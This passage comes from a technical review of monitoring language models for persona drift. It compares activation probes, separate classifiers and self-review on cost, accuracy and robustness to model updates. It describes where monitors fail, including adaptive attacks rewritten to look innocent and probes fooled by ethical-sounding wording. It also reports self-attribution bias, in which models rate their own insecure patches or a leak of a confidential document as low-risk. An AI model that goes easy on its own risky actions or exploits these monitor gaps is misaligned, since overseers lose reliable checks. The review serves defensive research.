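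|---|---|---|
| vLLM Hook | copied every layer's activations | 5–8 |
| TensorRT-LLM's debugging feature | copied every layer's activations | about 2 |
| DMI-Lib | copied every layer's activations | under 1.1 |
| Hooks, as measured by *ProbeX* | read activations for a probe | 2.9 on vLLM, 1.8 on SGLang |
| *ProbeX*'s operation inside the graph | read activations for a probe | about 1.0 |

A delay given as a percentage can also look small because the server was slow to begin with. In the tests of Li and colleagues, Kelp added 0.4 milliseconds per token, about 2% of the 22 milliseconds the model took to generate each one. On a server that takes only 7 milliseconds per token, the same delay would be nearly 6%.

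### Running the monitor inside the graph

DMI-Lib still has to move its data off the GPU, and the connection to main memory has limited bandwidth. In a deliberately extreme test with 325 capture points, processing prompts took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. When the connection is full, the operator can either let the model slow down or stop recording some requests. Skipping requests cut the added time from 692% to 56%, but it would leave gaps in a drift monitor's record, because each new turn of a conversation is a new request. DMI-Lib can prioritize chosen requests, so an operator could use this to keep recording conversations that already look suspicious.

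ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports that, for Qwen3 4B, DMI-Lib can capture about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's built-in extraction feature. Few drift monitors need that much. Kulkarni's probe and the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues each use one layer, which vLLM's feature can supply. In version 0.17.0, however, that feature worked only during prefill, so it suited monitors that run before the model starts its reply.

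Most probes can run on the GPU and send out only a score of a few bytes, so the activations don't need to leave it. In *ORIGAMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) describe a system that builds such programs into vLLM's recorded graph. They tested nine programs that read or change activations, on models of up to 123 billion parameters, with the server fully loaded. Throughput (tokens handled per second) fell by 1.84% on average, and a probe on one layer was among the programs that reduced it least. Six programs running together reduced throughput by 9.7%.

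They also compared OrigaMI with two popular research tools, NNsight and TransformerLens, by using each to change the activations of one layer in Llama 3.1 8B. The average time between tokens rose by 1.2% with OrigaMI, 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens.

OrigaMI can turn a program on or off in microseconds, and a program that is off adds no overhead. Without OrigaMI, an operator would have to restart the server, which took 28 to 60 seconds, or run it without CUDA graphs. So an operator could keep a compute-heavy monitor installed and turn it on only for doubtful conversations.

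Even inside the graph, a sparse autoencoder on one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6–9.1%, and five increased it by 13.5–42.8%. Sparse autoencoders also take up GPU memory that the server could use to cache conversations. In a test with Llama 3.1 70B, five autoencoders occupied 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. When OrigaMI turned them off and reused the memory, the server could handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

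Li, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that drift comes from the system prompt's shrinking share of attention, which a monitor could in principle track. But fast servers use FlashAttention, which never stores the attention weights, and recomputing them reduced throughput by 19.9%. OrigaMI's modified version of FlashAttention cut the loss to 5.2% by keeping only weights above a threshold. This might not work for the system prompt, whose share could consist of many small weights.

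In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) tested how many monitors one server can support. A GateWatch monitor is a short logical rule over a few sparse-autoencoder features, such as "feature A or B has appeared, and C has not". It computes only the features in its rule, 3.8 on average. On Gemma 2 9B, that takes about 14,000 multiplications per token, compared with 59 million for all the features in one layer. With 1,000 monitors running at once, the server kept 97–98% of its normal throughput.

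Readable rules cost some accuracy. Across 24 classification tasks, GateWatch averaged 80.5%, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary probes.

The same study found that merely holding on to activations is expensive. Storing the activations of all 42 layers until the last layer had finished reduced throughput by 7.2%, before any probe had used them. A linear probe can avoid this because its score is a sum with one term for each layer:

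w · h = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + w₄₂ · h₄₂.

The server can add each layer's term as soon as that layer finishes, then discard the activations. With 1,000 linear probes, this raised throughput from 92.3% to 95.2% of normal.

Only 48 of the 1,000 GateWatch monitors were real. The rest were synthetic copies with different features, so the large test measures overhead, not accuracy. It also used only one model on one GPU. David worked on both OrigaMI and GateWatch, so their results are not fully independent, but other groups report similar overhead. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, ran a probe on one layer inside the graph and could not distinguish its overhead from normal variation. Their probe checks for cache errors, not drift.

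Probes are therefore nearly free to run when they are built into the serving program. A probe attached with ordinary hooks can slow the whole service so much that a small separate classifier would cost less to run.

### Activations that the server never recomputes

Prefix caching lets the server skip reprocessing earlier turns, but a probe then gets no activations from them. For example, a probe that starts on turn twelve of the electrician's conversation has no activations from the first eleven turns.

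*ProbeX* measured the effect on requests that shared a long beginning. A probe that used only the last token of each prompt was unaffected, because the server always computes that token. Monitors that needed tokens from the middle of the prompt were "94.4% blind". Recomputing everything fixed this but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

A monitor that runs from the first turn can avoid the gap by saving its state. Kulkarni's trajectory features require saving the previous activation vector, the length of the last step, the total length so far and the number of turns. With a width of 5,376 and two bytes per number, this takes about 11 kilobytes per conversation. A CUSUM monitor has to save only its running total.

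Saved state also causes problems. If the server deletes a conversation from its cache to make room, it has to process the old turns again when the user returns. A monitor that adds up the scores of all the tokens it receives would then count those turns twice, so it also has to record the last token it counted. If the next turn goes to a different server, the system has to transfer the saved state there.

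A monitor turned on halfway through a conversation, as OrigaMI allows, has no saved state to load. The operator could store the model's activations in case a monitor needs them later. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a feature that does this, dividing the text the same way as for the cached keys and values. For a model like Gemma 3 27B, the activations from one layer would take up about 108 megabytes for a 10,000-token conversation.

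System prompts are easier to handle. A given system prompt at the start of the text produces essentially the same activations in every conversation, so an operator can compute the monitor's score for it once and reuse it.

The low overhead reported for GateWatch and OrigaMI doesn't show how well probes work with caching in long conversations, because GateWatch's main throughput test ran with prefix caching off and OrigaMI cannot yet run different programs on requests that share a cached prefix.

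*Prefix Probing* (2025) uses the watched model's cached keys and values instead of its earlier activations. It appends short test phrases to the conversation and has the model process only those. The added computation depends mainly on the number and length of the phrases and hardly at all on the length of the conversation.

### Reusing the draft module

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, apply the same idea to a much smaller part of the system. Many servers speed up writing with *speculative decoding*, in which a small draft module guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. In Qwen3.5 the draft module is a single layer, which its developers trained together with the main model. It uses the main model's last-layer activations and keeps its own cache for the whole conversation. A check works as follows:

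1. The monitor waits until the main model has confirmed the latest tokens.
2. It gives the draft module a learned vector in place of the next token.
3. The draft module processes this vector using its cached keys and values. The monitor can repeat the step with further learned vectors, feeding in the previous output each time.
4. A linear classifier converts the final output into a probability.
5. The server discards the temporary results, so the check does not affect the draft module's next guess.

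Training changes only the learned vectors and the linear classifier. With five vectors on Qwen3.5 27B, that comes to about 18,000 numbers.

The developers tested the method on four tasks. In the one closest to drift detection, the monitor had to decide whether a user's request contradicted the system prompt. These are the accuracies for Qwen3.5 27B, with one learned vector for Speculative Probing:

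| Monitor | Conflict with system prompt | Repetitive reasoning | Branching reasoning | Unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 81.7% | 88.5% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| MultiMax, a probe on every token | 93.5% | 89.5% | 81.5% | 77.8% |
| Speculative Probing | 91.3% | 90.5% | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.3% | 51.5% | 53.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | – | – | – | 74.5% |
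| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | – | – | – | 67.3% |

Speculative Probing matched or beat the larger classifiers on most of these tasks, but the comparison favours it because the three probes were trained on thousands of examples from the same collections as the test questions. The three separate classifiers had no training on those collections. Each test also had only 200 to 500 examples, so differences of two or three points mean little.

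A test on different data is more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues trained probes for the smaller Qwen3.5 9B on one collection of unsafe prompts and tested them on another. Speculative Probing, which used two learned vectors in this test, was right 79.0% of the time, while the other two probes were each right 69.0% of the time.

The method depends on a good draft module. On MiniCPM4.1 8B, whose draft module was added later, the method was 66.5% accurate on branching reasoning, slightly below the last-token probe's 68.0%. None of the tasks involved drift over many turns.

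The published cost comparison was calculated from formulas, not measured on a working server. In a 27-billion-parameter model with about 60 layers, one layer has roughly 450 million parameters, so a check with one learned vector would take about 0.9 billion operations. A 4-billion-parameter classifier needs nine times as many operations for a single token.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their method needs much less computation than MultiMax, which runs a small network on every token and keeps the highest scores. Their formula assumes that MultiMax processes the whole conversation at each check, but a monitor can save the highest scores so far and process only the new tokens. For a 500-token turn, that would take roughly 0.4 billion operations, so the two methods probably need about the same amount of computation when they check once per turn.

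### Costs outside the server

Probes need labelled examples, and the number varies widely. Speculative Probing used 5,000 to 10,000 examples per task and reports that it needs thousands to be competitive. GateWatch used 1,024 or fewer, including those it set aside for choosing between rules. For drift, each example may be a long conversation that somebody has to label turn by turn.

A separate classifier can supply the labels for training a probe. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, although labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the available data did not improve the probe. An operator who uses a large classifier to label data still has to pay for it, but only during training.

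When the watched model changes, the operator has to retrain the probe and set new thresholds. Most of the compute for retraining goes to running the training conversations through the new model. For 10,000 examples of 2,000 tokens, that is 20 million tokens, as many as in 2,000 of the 20-turn conversations above. GateWatch also needs a set of sparse autoencoders trained for the new model.

Smaller changes to the model can also affect probes. Operators often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. *ProbeX* found that four standard ways of doing this did not harm its probes, but crude rounding to four bits damaged one that detected privacy problems. A check that needed no new labels detected the damage.

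Probes need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through a text-only interface cannot use them. Even with open weights, someone has to adapt the serving program, and OrigaMI needs manual work for each new model design.

The table compares the monitors on an average turn of the 20-turn conversation. The watched model has 27 billion parameters and performs about 27 trillion operations per turn, excluding monitoring. The measured slowdowns come from various models and servers.

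| Monitor | Added operations per turn | Effect on the watched model's speed | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, starting afresh | 42 trillion | none if it has its own hardware | the text and a second model |
| The same classifier with a cache | 4 trillion | none if it has its own hardware | the text, a second model and memory for its cache |
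| Self-monitoring, with 50 tokens each for question and verdict | 5.4 trillion | about one second per verdict | the ability to prompt the model |
| Linear probe on all layers | 0.3 billion | 1.8–8 times the time per token with hooks, 0–10% more inside the graph | weights, labels, retraining for each model and saved state |
| Probe on all 16,384 autoencoder features of one layer | 88 billion | 3–9% more time per token | the same, plus an autoencoder for that model |
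| Speculative Probing, one check per turn | about 1 billion | estimated from formulas to be negligible | weights, a good draft module, thousands of labels and retraining for each model |

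## How reliable are probes on the model's own activations?

Probes built into the serving program add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, so the choice between a probe and a separate classifier depends largely on which makes fewer mistakes. Two detailed comparisons exist, one on high-stakes conversations and the other on requests for help with cyberattacks, but neither tested drift.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

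In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They were trained on about 8,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote in four languages, after the researchers removed those whose label could be guessed from a single word such as "trivial".

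A conversation produces one activation vector per token, but the monitor needs a single score. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of getting one:

- *mean*: the average of all the token scores;
- *last token*: the score of the final token alone;
- *maximum*: the highest token score;
- *maximum of rolling means*: the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens;
- *softmax*: an average that gives higher-scoring tokens more weight;
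- *attention*: an average weighted by a second learned score, which estimates how much each token matters.

They tested the probes on six collections of text unlike the training data, including medical notes, dialogues with AI assistants and statements about mental health. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes example scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

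The attention probe averaged 0.916. The softmax probe scored slightly higher, and the mean probe came close. The attention probe did better than any monitor built from a 1-billion-parameter language model and about as well as those built from models with 8 to 12 billion. Llama 3.3 70B did better when simply asked to judge the conversation, although the paper gives its score as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. A classifier that used only word counts did far worse than the attention probe.

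AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that produce far too many false alarms for a live service. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 true alarms and 99 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither kind of monitor should act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

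Real conversations would probably be even harder for the probes, because the researchers dropped test cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. But adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used clearly improved them, and with more examples they outperformed the 70-billion-parameter judge.

The probes compared worst with the other monitors on the mental-health statements, where nearly every text-based monitor beat them, and the researchers don't know why. Of the six collections, the mental-health statements are probably the closest to the electrician's conversation.

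### One harmful passage in a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. Some of their test prompts were much longer, with a request for help with a cyberattack placed before, after or between whole repositories of harmless code. Comparable prompts without such a request averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can miss a harmful token in a long prompt. Suppose a probe scores ordinary tokens at −1 and a harmful token at 6, and raises an alarm when the mean is above 0. In a five-token prompt with one harmful token, the mean is 0.4, which triggers the alarm. With another 95 ordinary tokens, the mean falls to −0.93 and the alarm isn't triggered.

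An attention probe gives each token a weight as well as a score. If token j has score sⱼ and attention value aⱼ, the overall score is

(exp(a₁)s₁ + exp(a₂)s₂ + …) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + …).

If a is 2 for the harmful token and 0 for the others, the harmful token gets 7.39 / 11.39 ≈ 65% of the weight in the short prompt, and the overall score is 3.54. In the long prompt, it gets only 7%, because the weights have to add up to 1 and the small weights on the other 99 tokens together outweigh it, so the score falls to −0.51.

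*MultiMax*, the design that Kramár and colleagues introduced, replaces the weighted average with the highest token score. The full version does this for several sets of learned scores, called heads, and adds up the results. In the example it gives 6 whatever the length of the prompt. The researchers also tried a compromise that calculates the attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

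| Prompt | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Windows of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, one harmful (score 6) | 0.4 | 3.54 | 6 | 3.54 |
| 100 tokens, one harmful (score 6) | −0.93 | −0.51 | 6 | 2.16 |
| 5 tokens, one odd but harmless (score 1) | −0.6 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 100 tokens, one odd but harmless (score 1) | −0.98 | −0.86 | 1 | −0.10 |

The last two rows show the opposite error, over-triggering. An attention probe over-triggers when it puts most of its weight on one misleading token, as in the third row. MultiMax over-triggers if even one such token appears anywhere in the prompt, which is more likely in a longer prompt.

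Kramár and colleagues write that they replaced softmax attention because it over-triggered on long prompts. Their results show it doing the reverse: the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 87.88% of the long attacks. These are the error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the same prompts:

| Test set | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Windows of ten | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
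|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, about cybersecurity | 11.41% | 10.07% | 4.70% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long, about code | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.76% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn, about cybersecurity | 8.20% | 3.28% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short | 13.69% | 9.98% | 15.31% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
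| Long | 99.13% | 87.88% | 0.4% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn | 63.32% | 35.91% | 30.50% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 5.17% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Adaptive attacks | 47.56% | 43.39% | 44.78% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

MultiMax and the windowed probe largely solved the problem of length. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved it, but cost 22 times as much. That probe missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts.

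The windowed probe missed about twice as many attacks spread over several turns as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, although the two missed the same share of short attacks. The probe's training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more data might close some of the gap. Flash raised more false alarms than the probe on harmless multi-turn conversations, but the reported rates for these conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 of them.

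All four probes missed more than 40% of adaptive attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to look innocent. One windowed variant had a weighted average of all the error rates of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro, although the paper describes it as better than every language-model classifier. The margins of error are too wide for this ranking to mean much.

The two studies favour different designs. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from averages, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, were looking for a short passage. Drift seems closer to McKenzie's case, since a change of character should affect most of a reply. An average over each turn would suit it better than a maximum over the whole conversation, which would not fall if the model recovered.

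Neither study scored replies while a model was generating them. The Gemini probes use only the activations of the user's prompt, and McKenzie and colleagues ran existing messages and dialogues through Llama. Both studies' error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would detect the assistant agreeing to a request late in a conversation.

### What a probe inherits from the model

A probe can only detect what the watched model represents. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how much this matters by training probes on 20 open models with up to a million labelled examples. In one task, the probe had to tell true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as which army someone served in. A probe cannot do this if the model never learned the fact.

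For the Qwen2.5 models, the lowest error they reached, measured as 1 − AUROC, was close to

E = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size cuts the error by about 14%. More labels bring a probe closer to this floor but not below it. Small models also need more labels: the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its floor, and the largest, with 72 billion, needed 240.

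By this formula, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would have an error of about 0.07, and one on a 4-billion-parameter model about 0.11. A separate classifier is limited in the same way, because it can use only what its own network represents. Its operator can choose a larger classifier, but few would pay for one as large as the model it watches, so the probe usually has the advantage in this respect.

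This limit matters most when the model misunderstands the user. In a simulated conversation described by Lu and colleagues, Qwen missed a possible allusion to suicide. A probe on Qwen's activations might have found the allusion if Qwen had represented it and still replied badly, but no probe could have found it if Qwen had not represented it at all. McKenzie and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they wrote test prompts by hand. Jokes sometimes lowered the probe's score on high-stakes requests, and the researchers suspect the model had misjudged the user's intent.

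Persona drift also changes a probe's input, because the drift is a movement of the model's activations. A probe trained on ordinary replies therefore receives less familiar input just when the operator needs it most. The closest evidence on how much this reduces accuracy is indirect. In the Gemini tests, for example, missed attacks jumped between short and multi-turn prompts, and Kulkarni's probe failed on real conversations after being trained on synthetic ones.

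An operator can't count on a drop in a probe's confidence as a warning that the probe is failing. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that a safety classifier broke down when the embeddings it takes as input were deliberately shifted, and that its stated confidence didn't reveal the failure.

### Probes after a model update

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, changed the models in twelve ways and tested the original probes on the changed models. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

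Compressing the model by storing its weights at lower precision caused a big drop in probe performance in only 1.9% of tests, which agrees with *ProbeX*'s results for standard methods. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, did so in 43–54% of tests. Across all tests, big drops were most common for probes that detect personal information (57%) and least common for probes that detect requests the model should refuse (8%).

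In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes on the model's responses, compared with 0.03 for probes on prompts. That is a bad sign for monitors that run during generation, although the check covered only 12 cases.

After the update, the model's activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. Probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. With this map, the old probes recovered at least half of their lost performance, or returned to an AUROC above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair.

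Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, then ran the probes unchanged on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The reasoning models had been fine-tuned on text from a stronger model. On the main test set, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

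This happened even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. As with the Assistant Axis, a linear probe's score doesn't change when activations move perpendicular to the probe's direction, so part of the rotation may not have affected the score.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Duan tested probes at six fixed layers and used only the last token of each prompt, while Tsatsos chose the best layer for each model and averaged over eight tokens. Duan's fine-tuning also targeted some of the behaviour the probes were meant to detect.

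A probe can also have a good AUROC and still fail seriously, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the operator sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that 1% of them exceed it. An update then raises every score, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations. The AUROC stays the same, but the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it.

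A probe can become unreliable when the model it monitors is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for a false positive rate of 1%, then kept probe and threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. When the base version of Mistral 7B became the chat version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. When Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe became too lenient, and its detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

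Across 18 tests, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had become outdated. Eight of these eleven failures came from the nine tests that started with a base model and used raw prompts. Only three came from the other nine tests, which mostly covered changes between versions or training stages of chat models and so are closer to what a chatbot operator would face. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in failures.

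To repair the probe, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. In the nine tests where they tried this, the false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But a new threshold can't restore detection if the update has made the probe worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. For the Mistral base model, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair. To repair a drift monitor this way, the operator would have to store complete harmless conversations instead of single prompts.

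Some probes trained on one model can also work on unrelated models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. Any model can process the same anchors, so the angles are roughly comparable across models. Probes trained on these angles kept on average at least 85% of their advantage over guessing when moved to another model, and they degraded less than ordinary probes when a model was updated. Kulkarni's trajectory probes, which used no anchors, were close to useless on other models.

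### Reasons to look inside the model

A language model asked to judge a conversation can be persuaded by it. By turn eleven, the electrician has given a patient, detailed account of his evidence, and a judge model might accept it, as the assistant did. A probe doesn't follow instructions or evaluate arguments. Its weights were fixed in advance by training on other data, and nothing in the conversation can change them.

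The conversation can still change the activations. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe failed on prompts that described unethical acts in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering". In another prompt, about a signal jammer, "jammer" had a high score, but the probe put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes" and classed the request as low-stakes. The wording alone had moved the probe's input in the same direction as an argument would.

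Probes can also predict what a model will do before it has written anything. Bakker and Louizos gave models multiple-choice questions and applied probes to the last token of the prompt. The probes predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of at least 0.995. They were less accurate at predicting further ahead. When models had written 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem, an ordinary probe predicted the correctness of the final answer with an AUROC of 0.78, and an anchored probe with 0.82.

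These results suggest that a probe could have flagged the assistant's "yes" on turn twelve before the electrician saw it. A good text classifier might have made the same prediction from the electrician's question, so the results don't show that a probe was necessary.

The advantage of probing activations also depends on keeping the probe out of the model's training, because training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable.

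### Which failures are specific to probes?

Unfamiliar data also causes problems for text classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model that Kramár and colleagues used as a classifier, missed 55.41% of the long attacks, far more than the windowed probe did. The windowed probe and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed a higher share of multi-turn attacks than of short ones.

Probes and separate classifiers both also flag harmless text because it contains alarming words. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classed a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". The base-model probes that Tsatsos tested flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts chosen to sound harmful. Wang, Shen and colleagues found that the smallest streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which uses only text, also flagged many requests of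 this kind. Tsatsos also summarises work by Wang, Wei and colleagues in which probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words. Simple word-count classifiers performed as well as those probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

A probe depends on the activations of the model it monitors, so an update to that model can invalidate the probe or its threshold even if users notice no difference in the replies. A text classifier is affected only if the new model writes differently. A probe also shares the monitored model's blind spots, whereas an operator can choose a separate classifier with different ones.

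Drift falls somewhere between the two groups. A long, strange conversation is unfamiliar to a text classifier too, and it is unclear whether the activations it produces differ more from the training data than its wording does. An operator could find out by running both monitors on the same drifting conversations and comparing their error rates at each turn. Training on long conversations should help either monitor, but only the probe would need retesting after every model update.

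## Can a model judge its own drift while it is writing?

An operator who has neither a probe nor a trained classifier can simply ask a language model whether the conversation has gone wrong. There are three ways to do this, which people often confuse:

- *Same conversation*: the model judges its replies where it wrote them, either at the end of a reply or in answer to a follow-up question.
- *Fresh context*: the same model judges the replies in a new conversation, where they appear as text for review.
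- *Different model*: another model judges the replies. This is a separate classifier, even if it is an ordinary chatbot with a suitable prompt.

Judging drift in the same conversation is attractive because it needs no second model and the full context is already available. In principle, the model could also stop mid-sentence when it detects a problem.

A self-check also takes little compute, because the conversation is already in the model's cache. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token, so a check that uses 100 tokens for the question and verdict takes about 5.4 trillion. A fresh-context judge can't use that cache because it receives the transcript in a different format. Even if it keeps its own cache between turns, it has to process each new turn as well as the question and verdict. For a 500-token turn, that makes 600 tokens and about 32 trillion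 operations, six times as many as the self-check.

### The same patch, rated in different places

Khullar and colleagues measured how much accuracy this saving costs. In one test, models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems and rated the correctness of each patch. They gave the rating in one of three places:

- in the same turn, straight after writing the patch;
- in the next turn, in answer to a follow-up question;
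- in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message.

The researchers ran each program's own tests to find out which patches worked, then used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means GPT-5 rated a failing patch above a working one in roughly 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs, respectively. The ratings rose most for failing patches, which are the ones a monitor has to catch.

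The effect was sometimes much larger. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias. It depends on where the text appears, not on what the prompt says about who wrote it. In a new conversation, telling the model it had written the patch usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

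Ordinary tests can easily miss the problem. A developer would typically insert a fixed set of good and bad patches into a conversation as if the model had written them, then check its ratings. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches this way, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, because in this setting the bias appeared mainly when a model rated text it had written itself. A developer relying on this test would expect far better accuracy than the monitor achieves in use, and might choose the wrong threshold. By the same reasoning, an operator testing whether a model can monitor its own drift should use conversations in which that model drifted.

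### When does a second model help?

The results for GPT-5 suggest that a fresh context solves most of the problem, at least for code. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared all three arrangements and found a much smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each in separate sessions. Reviewers listed the errors they found, in 900 review sessions altogether. These are the average F1 scores for six of the ten conditions:

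| Reviewer | Where it reviewed | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | same conversation | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass | same conversation | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | fresh context | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | fresh context | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | fresh context | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | fresh context | 27.0% |

The second pass was significantly worse than Claude's review in a fresh context, and no other condition differed significantly from that review. Using a fresh context gained 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The gain may have been small because Claude had not made the planted errors itself, so it had no commitment to them. Khullar and colleagues tested models on mistakes the models had made themselves.

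A second model helped most when Song combined its findings with Claude's. One fresh-context review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the outside models, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the same conversation.

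The data also have serious problems. Song excluded one set of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song could not check the other Claude reviews against raw output. A program matched findings to errors partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have undercounted the errors found by Claude's fresh-context reviews, many of which were in English.

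### Noticing an error without being asked

A model can stop itself in the middle of a reply only if it notices the problem without a reviewer asking about it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by inserting the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and letting the model continue.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

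1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28.4% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.284 / 0.8 = 64.5%. This was the average for 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

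The models were often able to correct their errors but did not. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because typical example conversations contain almost no corrections. Text written by reasoning models contains many, so newer models trained on it may have a smaller blind spot.

Tests with inserted errors probably exaggerate how much it helps to attribute a mistake to the user. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models detected only 4.3–10.8% of these errors. They may have lacked the knowledge needed to detect the rest.

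### Does confidence fall when the model goes wrong?

An operator can also ask a model to state its confidence as it writes, and treat a drop in confidence as a warning. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four models solve mathematics problems. After each step, the models gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that the whole solution was on track. Claude Opus 5.5 then identified the first wrong step in each of 2,017 faulty solutions.

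Average confidence at that step was between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence that the solution was on track fell by ten points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, and in no more than 1.6% for the others. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.561, barely better than guessing. All four models are small (7 to 14.7 billion parameters), so larger ones may do better.

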